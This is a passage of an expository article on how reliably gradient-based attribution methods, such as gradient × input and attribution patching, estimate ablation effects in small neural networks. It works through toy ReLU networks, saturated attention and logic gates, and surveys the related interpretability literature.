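# How Reliably Gradient-Based Attribution Recovers the Computations of Small Neural Networks

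## Small networks, known functions and what it means to decompose them

Gradient-based attribution methods score the parts of a neural network by how strongly the network's output responds to each of them. A part can be an input, a single neuron, a direction in the space of a layer's values, or a piece of the network's weights. These methods need little compute, because one backward pass through the network scores every part at once. Researchers use them to explain single predictions and, more ambitiously, to break a network into the mechanisms that make it work. The scores are hard to check in a large network because nobody knows the correct answer. They are easier to check in small networks that compute simple, known functions, such as the larger of two numbers or a sum on a clock face.

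### A network with two neurons

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. This one takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs the larger:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

y = ½(a + b + h₁ + h₂)

The two neurons are h₁ and h₂. Each multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers called weights (1 and −1 for h₁, −1 and 1 for h₂), adds the products, and applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. The term a + b reaches the output without passing through either neuron. A bypass like this, which adds a layer's input to its output, is called a residual connection. With a = 3 and b = 1, the activations are 2 and 0, and the output is ½(4 + 2 + 0) = 3.

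Training normally sets a network's weights, starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps to reduce the error on examples. Transformers, the networks behind language models, alternate layers of neurons with attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Both read from and add to one running vector, the residual stream. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a kind of memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

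A derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. At a = 3 and b = 1, raising a slightly raises the output by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to a is 1. Raising b slightly leaves the output unchanged, because the resulting decrease in h₁ cancels what b adds through the residual connection, so the derivative with respect to b is 0. The gradient is the list of all such derivatives.

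Ablation is a cruder test, which removes part of the network and measures how the output changes. Removing a part means replacing its value with another, called the baseline. Setting h₁ to zero drops the output from 3 to 2, an ablation effect of 1. If the baseline is instead the neuron's average over some dataset, say 0.5, the output drops only to 2.25 and the effect is 0.75. Both results are correct, but zero compares the network with one whose neuron is inactive, while the average compares it with one whose neuron carries no information about this particular input. An ablation effect therefore means very little unless its baseline is stated. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, lists zero, the mean and a third option, resampling, which uses the part's value on another input.

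Gradient attribution estimates the effect of ablating a part without carrying out the ablation. It multiplies the output's derivative with respect to that part by the part's distance from the baseline. For h₁ and a baseline of zero, this gives ½ × 2 = 1, which is exact. For the input a, it gives 1 × 3 = 3, but setting a to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, an effect of only 2. The estimate is too large because the derivative at a = 3 does not reflect the bend at a = 1, below which b is larger and the output stops falling.

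### Which inputs mattered, and which steps produced the output

The scores for a and b describe the inputs and don't show that the network uses subtraction or ReLU. In a survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise note that input attribution in general can show which features of an input matter for a prediction, but not necessarily how the model processes them. For the toy network, this limit follows logically. A network that computes y = b + ReLU(a − b) also returns the larger of two numbers, with one neuron instead of two. Since the two networks agree on every input, any score that depends only on how outputs vary with inputs must be the same for both.

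Scores for a network's internal components can reveal more of its computation than scores for its inputs, and they don't require new methods. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that the two kinds of attribution share their core techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they score.

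Knowing a network's internal steps matters in practice because a model can do well on a test for bad reasons. Two models with identical outputs may run different computations, one of them a shortcut that breaks when the inputs change, and Barez and colleagues point out that outputs alone may not distinguish them until something fails in use. Researchers therefore study mechanisms, the separate pieces of computation that a network combines. They often describe these mechanisms as a circuit, the subset of a network's parts and connections that is causally responsible for one behaviour.

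*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) accepts that describing a network neuron by neuron would be perfectly accurate, but argues that the description would be needlessly long and would divide the network in the wrong places. One neuron often serves several unrelated computations, and one computation often spreads over several neurons, heads or layers. Superposition adds to the problem. A network can store more features (properties of the input that it represents) than a layer has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions that interfere slightly with each other.

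Their alternative is to write all of a network's weights as one vector and split it into parameter components, which are vectors of the same length that add up to the original. Leaving aside the bypass, the toy network's weights are (1, −1, −1, 1, ½, ½), which split into (1, −1, 0, 0, ½, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, ½). Whenever a exceeds b, deleting the second component doesn't change the output, so a researcher can study the first on its own. Braun and colleagues expect that real networks also need only a few of their mechanisms for any one input. Each component in the toy network is a single neuron, but the definition doesn't require this.

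Finding exactly which components an input needs would require running the network once for every combination of ablations, which is infeasible because a hundred components have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Braun and colleagues therefore use gradients to score the components instead, so the quality of their decomposition depends on the quality of those scores.

### How anyone can know the right answer

An odd-looking attribution score may mean that the method has failed or that the model has learned to use the wrong features. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński et al., 2026) illustrates this with molecules, where a method may highlight the wrong atoms for either reason. Telling the two apart requires a ground-truth mechanism, which is a step of computation that a part of the network is known to perform because someone built it that way or worked it out independently. There are several ways to get one, but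 the methods that give more certainty generally use networks that are less like trained ones.

Writing the weights by hand is the surest way to know what a network computes. Matuszek and colleagues did this for 14 networks that each detect one chemical pattern, then confirmed on millions of molecules that the detectors made no mistakes. It is unclear how far attribution failures found in these networks extend to others, because the researchers built an unusual architecture to make setting the weights by hand possible. They do not claim that the same failures occur as often, or at all, in other designs.

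Writing weights by hand can be automated. Tracr, a compiler built by Lindner and colleagues, translates short programs into transformer weights. One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far were the letter x. A layer of neurons marks each x with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks. Each variable has its own subspace of the residual stream, so we know exactly where to find it. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpBench* that compiled networks are poor stand-ins for trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues had already tried compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions to force some overlap, but parts that are entirely zero stay zero after compression.

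Gupta and colleagues instead train a transformer to implement a chosen circuit. They take a known program and an ordinary transformer, and overwrite one step of the program with the value it would have on a different input. They overwrite the matching head or layer of the transformer in the same way, and train the transformer until both give the same altered answer. An earlier version of the technique allowed parts of the transformer with no assigned role to influence the output. Their stricter version also overwrites those parts during training and penalises any resulting change in the output.

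Even so, the unassigned parts stay constant only on inputs like those used in training, and they may still add a constant to the output. Zero-ablating a part outside the circuit could therefore change the output, while resampling it would not. The ground truth also assigns roles only to whole heads and whole layers of neurons, without specifying what happens inside them. Training often fails, too. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to extend the collection with 30 programs but had to discard 21, because the trained transformers did not reproduce their program on new inputs.

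The most realistic option is to train a network in the ordinary way and reverse-engineer it by other means. The ground truth is then itself an interpretation, which later work may revise. The standard example is addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, concluded that networks trained on this task had learned different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined trained models that the earlier team had released and argued that they all use the same algorithm. A good numerical fit does not settle such disputes. In a check in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the formulas for either algorithm explained 81 per cent of the variance in synthetic data generated from the other.

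Knowing the function that a network was trained on is weaker still, as a toy model from Braun and colleagues shows. The network had to return x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, most of them zero at any one time, using only 50 neurons. The obvious solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. The trained network did better than that, which suggested that it was computing 100 ReLU functions on 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The inputs travel along it in random directions that are not quite perpendicular, so a little of every input leaks into every output, and the neurons were in effect learning to correct this leak as well as to compute ReLU. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the leak, the trained network no longer beat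 the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with the leak and then continued training without it, the advantage disappeared at once.

So for more than a year, the model served as a test case for decomposition under a label that misdescribed its computation. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), however, a version trained with a different error measure does appear to compute more functions than it has neurons.

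### From pruning to patching

The basic idea predates most of this vocabulary. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky sought to remove unneeded units from small networks. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, which is an ablation effect. Measuring this directly required a full pass through the training data for each unit, so they estimated it with a derivative. They also explained why weights alone don't show how important a unit is. A unit with large outgoing weights may still have little influence, because its effects cancel or because the units it feeds are near saturation, where further input barely changes their output.

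The network in the first demonstration had four inputs, but only A was needed to get the right answer. The other inputs correlated with the answer less strongly, and the trained weights followed those correlations: 3.15 for A, 1.23 for B, 0.83 for C and about zero for D. Unlike the weights, the derivative estimate singled out A, giving it 0.46 and the others values within 0.03 of zero.

Gradients with respect to inputs became popular through computer vision. Zhang and colleagues trace the saliency map, an image that shows how sensitive a classifier's output is to each pixel, to work by Simonyan and others in 2013. About a decade later, Nanda's *Attribution Patching* returned to gradients with respect to internal activations. The technique approximates activation patching, which copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and records how the output changes.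 Activation patching needs a separate run for each activation, but attribution patching estimates all of these changes from two forward runs and one backward run. Nanda estimated that this reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000 for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model. He presented the technique as a way to find candidates for more rigorous tests.

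### What counts as a reliable score

"Reliable" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a method can be reliable in one sense but not another. In the narrowest, numerical sense, a method is reliable if its score equals the ablation effect. In the toy network, this holds for h₁ but not for a. Mozer and Smolensky's exact relevance for input A was 5.36, more than ten times the estimate of 0.46, although they may have computed the two from different error measures. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified two classes of failure in attribution patching that produce false negatives, which are parts that matter but score close to zero.

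Often only the ranking of the parts matters. Pruning requires knowing which unit to remove next, and a circuit search requires the right parts near the top of the list. The choice of error measure can change the ranking. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units on a rule with one exception, so that one unit handled fifteen cases and the other handled one. The units' estimated scores were 1.49 and 0.17 using the absolute error, but 0.029 and 0.033 using the squared error, which ranked them in the wrong order. The derivative of the squared error shrinks with the error, and the exception had the most error left because it was learned last. Even accurate ablation effects do not guarantee a good ranking. If two parts do the same work, removing either one alone changes little, so both look dispensable.

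The most demanding test of a result is whether it describes the algorithm. In Nanda's example, a language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". Patching shows that information about the second "John" stays at that word's position through the early layers and moves to the end of the sentence around layers 7 and 8. Two possible circuits fit these results equally well. One detects at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and sends that information to the end, while the other sends the name itself and checks for repeats there.

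## How a derivative becomes an estimate of what a part does

A gradient attribution score estimates the effect of an ablation, using a standard approximation from calculus. The derivation also gives the estimate's error.

### The first-order approximation

Take one part of a network and hold fixed everything that doesn't depend on it. The output is then a function f of that part's value x. Call the baseline x₀. The Taylor expansion predicts the output at x₀ from the behaviour of the function at x:

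f(x₀) = f(x) + f′(x)(x₀ − x) + ½f″(x)(x₀ − x)² + …

Here f′ is the derivative and f″ is the curvature, the rate at which the derivative itself changes. Rearranging gives the ablation effect:

f(x) − f(x₀) = f′(x)(x − x₀) − ½f″(x)(x − x₀)² + …

Gradient attribution keeps only the first term on the right, the derivative times the displacement from the baseline. Geometrically, it follows the tangent line from x back to the baseline instead of the curve. For f(x) = x² with x = 3 and a baseline of zero, the derivative is 6 and the score is 18, but the ablation lowers the output by only 9. The curvature term of −9 accounts for the whole error because the expansion of x² has no higher-order terms.

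The formula is the same for every kind of part. For an input with a baseline of zero, the score is the derivative times the input, which the literature calls gradient × input. For a hidden activation whose replacement value comes from another prompt, the formula is attribution patching. Write n(p) for the activation on the original prompt p, n(q) for its value on the other prompt q, and L for the measured output, which is often the gap between a language model's scores for a right and a wrong next word. Then

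score = (n(p) − n(q)) · ∂L/∂n

where ∂L/∂n is the derivative on prompt p. An attention head's output is a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Many papers subtract in the opposite order and report the change that the patch causes, which reverses the sign. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute value of the score over many pairs of prompts, because scores of opposite sign would otherwise cancel.

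For a weight with a baseline of zero, the score is the weight times its derivative. In the toy network at a = 3 and b = 1, raising the weight from a to h₁ by a small amount raises h₁ by three times that amount and the output by half as much as h₁, so the derivative is 1.5. The weight is 1, so the score is also 1.5. Pruning researchers have used this formula for decades. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) traces it back to Mozer and Smolensky's work and lists later methods that take the score's absolute value or its square.

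The derivative also depends on which output the researcher measures. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that KL divergence, a popular choice, makes the method useless because every part would score zero. KL divergence measures how far a model's predictions have moved from a reference, here the unmodified model's predictions. It is zero before any ablation and can never be negative, so the unmodified model is at a minimum, where every derivative is zero. The paper instead uses measures specific to each task, such as the difference between two candidate answers' scores.

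### One backward pass for every part

A forward pass is an ordinary run of a network, from inputs to output. A backward pass works from the output towards the inputs, computing a derivative for each part. By the chain rule, a part's derivative is found by taking each part it feeds, multiplying that part's derivative by the strength of the connection, and adding up the results.

In the toy network at a = 3 and b = 1, the derivatives for h₁ and h₂ are both ½, since each neuron feeds the output with that weight. One step further back, the derivative for a is 1. The active neuron h₁ contributes ½, the residual connection contributes another ½, and h₂ contributes nothing because it is inactive. Each derivative reuses the ones already computed, so no part needs a separate run.

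Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Scoring every part against a baseline of zero therefore takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, and attribution patching takes about four, because it needs an extra run to collect the replacement values. With only two neurons to score, exact ablation also takes three forward passes, one for each neuron and one for the unmodified network, so using the gradient saves no compute. At the other extreme, Kramár and colleagues consider Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching each of them would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts.

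Small networks make good tests largely because of this difference. A researcher can measure how far off the scores are by running all the single ablations and comparing the results with the scores.

The same backward pass also gives the derivatives needed to score the connections between parts, which Syed and colleagues do to find circuits. A head or neuron receives a sum of contributions from earlier parts. Adding a small amount to any one contribution changes the sum by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to each contribution equals the derivative with respect to the sum. Each connection's score is this derivative times the change in its contribution.

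With baselines of zero, a weight and its connection therefore get the same score. If a weight w multiplies an activation h, the connection contributes wh, and the derivative with respect to w is h times the derivative at the receiving end. Multiplying this by w gives wh times the derivative at the receiving end, which is the connection's score. This holds when the network uses the weight once. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so a weight's score is the sum of the scores of all its uses.

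### Sensitivity and effect

The derivative alone measures sensitivity, and it can rank parts very differently from the derivative times the displacement. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model of two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested and C is the total capital after ten years. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But if the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000.

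Sensitivity is the right quantity for someone deciding what to change. Ancona and colleagues give the example of adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an input that change the output a lot. But sensitivity can be badly misleading as an explanation of an output the network has already produced. In the toy network, h₁ and h₂ have the same derivative, ½, even though h₂ is inactive and removing it does nothing. Multiplying the derivatives by the activations gives 1 and 0, which are the correct effects. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same problem in a regression test with known effects, where the gradient alone gave scores close to one throughout for the inputs with linear effects.

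The two quantities also have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and an effect in units of output. If the investor counts the second investment in cents, its derivative falls from 10 to 0.1, but its score stays at $10,000.

This matters more inside a network, where activations have no natural unit. Doubling the weights into h₁ and halving the weight out of it leaves the toy network's output unchanged on every input. The derivative for h₁ drops from ½ to ¼ and its activation rises from 2 to 4, so the score is still 1. Ranking neurons by their derivatives alone would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

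### When the estimate is exact

Ancona and colleagues write the effect of removing one input as the input times its average derivative between zero and the input's actual value. For x² at x = 3, the derivative falls steadily from 6 to 0 as x goes to 0, so its average is 3, and 3 × 3 gives the correct effect of 9. Gradient attribution uses the derivative at the input's actual value instead of this average, so it is exact whenever the two are equal.

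The score is certain to equal the actual effect of the ablation if the output is linear in the part throughout the ablation, because the derivative then stays constant. In a plain ReLU network, this holds for any single input, neuron or weight as long as no ReLU switches on or off before the part reaches its baseline. A ReLU that reaches zero only at the baseline doesn't affect the result. In the toy network, h₁ connects to the output through only a fixed weight, so its score is always exact. The score for a was too large because lowering a to zero switches h₁ off and h₂ on.

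Linearity guarantees a correct score, but the score can also be right by luck if several ReLUs switch during an ablation and their errors cancel. A more worrying error occurs when the function levels off before the part reaches its actual value, as in an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The score is then zero however much the part matters.

Transformers contain smooth nonlinear operations, so exact linearity is rare, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how much the output curves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of attribution patching into the curvature term from the Taylor expansion and a remainder that grows no faster than the cube of the displacement. Where the curvature term dominates, halving the displacement halves the score but cuts the error to a quarter.

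That fits what Nanda found in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for the outputs of individual attention heads, but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first layer of neurons, whose output makes up much of the stream at that depth. He attributes this partly to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so whether a change is small depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream.

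The errors can be large. In Zhang and Wang's tests of fourteen combinations of model and task, the average error on the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread of the true effects. Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects for the connections of a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates were also about twice as large as the exact effects on average. When they gradually changed one badly misestimated connection from its original value to its replacement, the output curved away from the tangent line, as expected from the expansion.

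One cannot tell from a part alone whether to trust its score, because that depends on how linear the computation is between the part and the output. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with that of the full network's output. The network's curvature was between 2 and 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was close to zero.

### Scores that add up and are still wrong

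Completeness looks like a natural check on a set of scores. If they add up to the output's change from the baseline, nothing seems to be missing. A function of two inputs shows why this isn't enough:

f(a, b) = ReLU(2a + b) − ReLU(b)

At a = 1 and b = 1, both ReLUs are active and the output is 3 − 1 = 2. The derivative is 2 for a and 0 for b, since b raises both terms equally. With baselines of zero, the scores are 2 and 0. Setting a to zero lowers the output to 0, and setting b to zero leaves it at 2. Each score equals the corresponding ablation effect, and the two scores add up to the output.

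If b changes to −1, the second ReLU is off and the output is 1 − 0 = 1. The derivatives are 2 and 1, so the scores are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × (−1) = −1. They still sum to the output, but the score for a is twice its effect. Setting a to zero lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0, because the first ReLU switches off at a = ½ and lowering a further doesn't change the output. The score for b is correct, because setting b to zero raises the output from 1 to 2.

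The sum is correct because scaling both inputs by any positive factor scales the output by the same factor. Shrinking a and b together towards zero therefore never switches a ReLU, and the output falls in a straight line. The derivative along this line is constant, so the scores must add up to the total. Averaging the gradient along the line would give the same scores, including the wrong one. Setting a alone to zero moves the inputs in a different direction, and the first ReLU does switch. Completeness holds exactly here, but it concerns removing all the parts together and does not show whether either part's score is correct on its own.

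*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that gradient × input sums to the output in any ReLU network without biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its input, so the output no longer scales in proportion to the input. For example, ReLU(a − 1) outputs 2 at a = 3, but the score for a is 3. Counting the bias as a part with a score of −1 makes the scores sum to the output again.

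No method can give this function's two inputs scores that match the effect of removing each one alone and also sum to the effect of removing both. At a = 1 and b = −1, the single effects are 1 and −1, which sum to 0, but removing both inputs lowers the output by 1. Ancona and colleagues compare five attribution methods, including exact single ablation, and prove more generally that the scores predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. On a shallow text classifier that was close to linear, all five methods agreed, and the sums of their scores tracked joint ablations almost perfectly.

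### Scores that are right and do not add up

The reverse also happens, and weights are the simplest case. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a chain of three weights:

y = w₁ × w₂ × w₃ = 1 × 2 × 4 = 8

When a network's output is the product of three weights, 1, 2 and 4, the derivative with respect to each weight is the product of the other two. The derivatives are 8, 4 and 2, so the gradient alone ranks the smallest weight highest. Multiplying each derivative by its weight gives 8 every time, which is exactly how much the output falls when that weight alone is set to zero. But the three scores sum to 24, three times the output.

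The scores depend on the baseline. If an absent weight means one that leaves the signal unchanged, the baseline is 1, and the scores become 0, 4 and 6 instead of being equal. This baseline fits the intuition that the weight of 4 does more than the weight of 1, which only passes the signal along.

| Weight | Derivative | Score and exact effect, baseline 0 | Score and exact effect, baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
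| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Sum of the three | – | 24 | 10 |
| Effect of changing all three | – | 8 | 7 |

Each score in both columns is exact, because the output is linear in each weight when the others are held fixed. But the scores in each column don't sum to the total change in the output when all the weights change together.

For the baseline of zero, Euler's theorem gives the exact size of the overcount. A function is homogeneous of degree m if multiplying all its arguments by a positive number k multiplies its value by kᵐ:

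f(kw) = kᵐ f(w)

Differentiating both sides with respect to k and then setting k = 1 gives

w₁ ∂f/∂w₁ + w₂ ∂f/∂w₂ + … = m f(w)

The left side is the sum of the gradient × weight scores. Doubling all three weights in the chain multiplies the output by 2³ = 8, so the degree is 3 and the scores must sum to three times the output, or 3 × 8 = 24. The previous function had degree 1 in its inputs, so its scores summed to the output itself. The theorem also explains why each weight's score is 8. The product is homogeneous of degree 1 in each weight separately, so multiplying any weight by its gradient gives the full output, a fact that *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) uses.

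*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that Euler's theorem extends to ReLU networks, despite their kinks. According to *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025), a ReLU network with m layers and no biases has degree m in its weights. The weight scores in such a ten-layer network therefore sum to ten times the output. Parameter components can also be overcounted, because they can span several layers. A component that contained all three weights of the chain would score 24 for an effect of 8.

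Tanaka and colleagues explain the extra copies by proving that, in networks with ReLU or similar activations, the scores of the weights into a hidden neuron (counting its bias) have the same sum as the scores of the weights out of it. In the toy network at a = 3 and b = 1, the weights into h₁ score 1.5 and −0.5, and the weight out of it scores 1. It follows that the scores have the same total over every set of weights whose removal would disconnect the inputs from the output, such as a full layer in a network without residual connections. Each layer's scores add up to the whole output, so summing over all the layers counts the output once per layer.

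Nanda gives a matching rule for activations. The scores of the attention heads in one layer add up to the score of that layer's attention output, but the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't be meaningfully added, because the later head may be passing on what the earlier one computed.

Equal totals also distort rankings. If two layers have the same total and one has ten times as many weights, its average score is a tenth as large. Tanaka and colleagues studied pruning methods that score all the weights of an untrained image classifier once and then delete the lowest-scoring ones. Under heavy pruning, the gradient-based methods emptied the largest layer while weights remained elsewhere, which cut the network in two. Recomputing the scores after each small round of deletions helps because the surviving weights of a shrinking layer share the same total, so their scores rise.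 Tanaka and colleagues proved that this avoids emptying a layer whenever it can be avoided, provided the scores are positive and each round is small enough.

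## Where the estimate fails in simple functions

Networks with one or two neurons can show the main ways gradient attribution fails. Some failures are errors in the linear estimate, and running the ablation instead removes them. Others also affect exact ablation of one part at a time. Both kinds can give a score of zero to a part that matters, so they are easy to confuse. The examples below use baselines of zero unless stated otherwise.

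### Saturation

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. For any x below 1, the score equals the effect of setting x to zero. Above 1, the function is flat, so the derivative and the score are both 0. But changing x from 2 to 0, for example, lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Just above a threshold, the score is instead too large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the score are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01 but the score is 10.01, about a thousand times as large.

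Multiplication can inflate a score too. An attention head compares positions by multiplying a query by a key, and both can depend on the same input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-number example in which an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the input's score is 360. The product is 20 times the input squared, so the score is twice the effect, as it was for x².

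Overestimates are usually a smaller problem than underestimates. Kramár and colleagues point out that researchers can catch false positives by running real ablations on the highest-scoring parts. Parts that score close to zero don't get this check, so researchers can miss false negatives.

Whether an input is in a flat region can depend on another input. For example, the smaller of two numbers can be written as min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). At a = 3 and b = 1 the derivatives are 0 and 1, so a scores 0 and b scores 1. But setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a's score is wrong even though the scores add up to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues found that the basic version of their method, DeepLIFT, which replaces derivatives with finite differences from a baseline, also attributed the whole output to the smaller input.

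### Saturated attention

Attention heads saturate because of softmax, the function that decides how much a head reads from each position. The head computes an attention score for every position, and softmax turns these into positive weights that sum to 1. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the attention score. With two positions, whose attention scores are a and 0, the weight on the first is

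s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

and its derivative with respect to a is s(1 − s). Suppose the first position holds the value 1 and the second holds 0, so that the head's output is simply s. The table compares the gradient attribution for a with the exact effect of setting a to zero, which splits the attention evenly.

| Attention score a | Weight s | Derivative s(1 − s) | Gradient attribution | Exact effect |
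|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.00034 | 0.0027 | 0.4997 |

The estimate is 15 per cent too low at a = 1 and too low by a factor of 186 at a = 8. It captures a smaller share of the true effect as a head attends more firmly to one position.

According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a position with a small attention weight α gains a large one only after its attention score changes by about log(1/α). At a = 8 the second position has a weight of 0.00034, and log(1/0.00034) is about 8. So a must fall most of the way to zero before the head's attention moves noticeably, and the derivative at a = 8 doesn't reflect this.

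Taking the derivative at the other end of the ablation doesn't necessarily help. If a patch changes a from 8 to −8, the head switches almost completely from one position to the other, but the derivative is 0.00034 at both ends because the switch happens between them. *EAP-GP* (2025) describes the same pattern in circuit searches, with gradients close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path between two activations. Integrated gradients does include gradients from the middle of the path.

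Kramár and colleagues identified saturated attention as one of the two common causes of false negatives in attribution patching. They tested Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, on a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, replacing activations with those from a prompt about Beijing. For every attention head, they ranked the queries, keys, values and outputs by true effect and by estimated effect. Many queries and keys with large true effects ranked far too low by estimated effect, and replacing many of these changed an attention weight a lot. A head's values and outputs don't pass through its own softmax, so this problem doesn't affect them.

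The same reasoning shows that a neuron should be scored after its activation function. In the network that returns the larger of two numbers, suppose a patch changes the input to h₁'s ReLU from 2 to −3. The activation falls from 2 to 0 and the output falls by 1. Scoring the activation gives ½ × 2 = 1, which is correct, but scoring the ReLU's input gives ½ × 5 = 2.5 for the same patch. Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the activation for this reason.

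Zhang and Wang found a matching difference in language models. Adding the curvature term to the estimate reduced its error by 56 to 67 per cent for neurons scored before the activation function, but only 2 to 7 per cent for neurons scored after it. They attribute the small gain to the output being nearly linear in the activation. This explanation is in slight tension with their finding that a neuron's own curvature barely predicts the curvature of the whole network's output.

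### Three logic gates

Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let s = a + b. A single neuron, ReLU(s − 1), is active only when both inputs are 1. It is enough to build three logic gates:

AND = ReLU(s − 1)

OR = s − ReLU(s − 1)

XOR = s − 2 ReLU(s − 1)

XOR (exclusive or) is 1 when exactly one input is 1. When both inputs are 1, the neuron is active, and the derivative with respect to either input is 1 for AND, 1 − 1 = 0 for OR and 1 − 2 = −1 for XOR.

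| Gate at a = b = 1 | Output | Scores for a and b | Effects of removing a alone and b alone | Sum of the scores | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −2 | 0 |

Each score equals the exact effect of removing that input alone. Removing one input lowers s from 2 to 1, and the output is linear over that range because the neuron reaches zero only at the end. But for all three gates, the sum of the scores differs from the effect of removing both inputs. AND's scores add up to twice its output. OR's scores are both zero, although removing both inputs changes the output. XOR's scores are both negative, although removing both inputs leaves the output at 0.

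OR is the same saturating function as before, because s − ReLU(s − 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s) for every s. If a researcher treats s as one part with the value 2, the estimate is wrong, because the score is 0 and the effect is 1. Treating a and b as separate parts makes the estimate right, since each has a score of 0 and an effect of 0. The function and its slope are the same in both cases, so whether the zero is an error of the estimate or a limit of ablating one part at a time depends on how the researcher divides the network.

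Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tested three kinds of circuit search on a one-layer transformer. Its two attention heads each output 1, and their sum was fed into a unit that computed AND, OR or plain addition. The first search removes connections one after another and keeps a removal if the output hardly changes, the second trains a mask over the connections, and the third is attribution patching. All three found both heads for AND and for addition. For OR, the first two found one head and attribution patching found neither.

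The one-by-one search finds one of the OR gate's two inputs because it keeps earlier removals in place. Once it has removed a, the sum is 1, so removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0 and the search retains b. If it had started with b, it would have retained a. Attribution patching scores each input while the other is still present, so it does not detect this drop.

The result reverses if researchers start with both inputs off and estimate the effect of switching one on, which the literature calls denoising. At a = b = 0, the derivatives are 0 for AND, 1 for OR and 1 for XOR, which match the exact effects of switching on one input. Both of OR's inputs now have a nonzero estimate, while AND's inputs seem irrelevant because switching on only one does nothing. Chen and colleagues also got this result in their transformer. XOR's inputs have an effect from either starting point, but the sign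 changes from −1 to 1.

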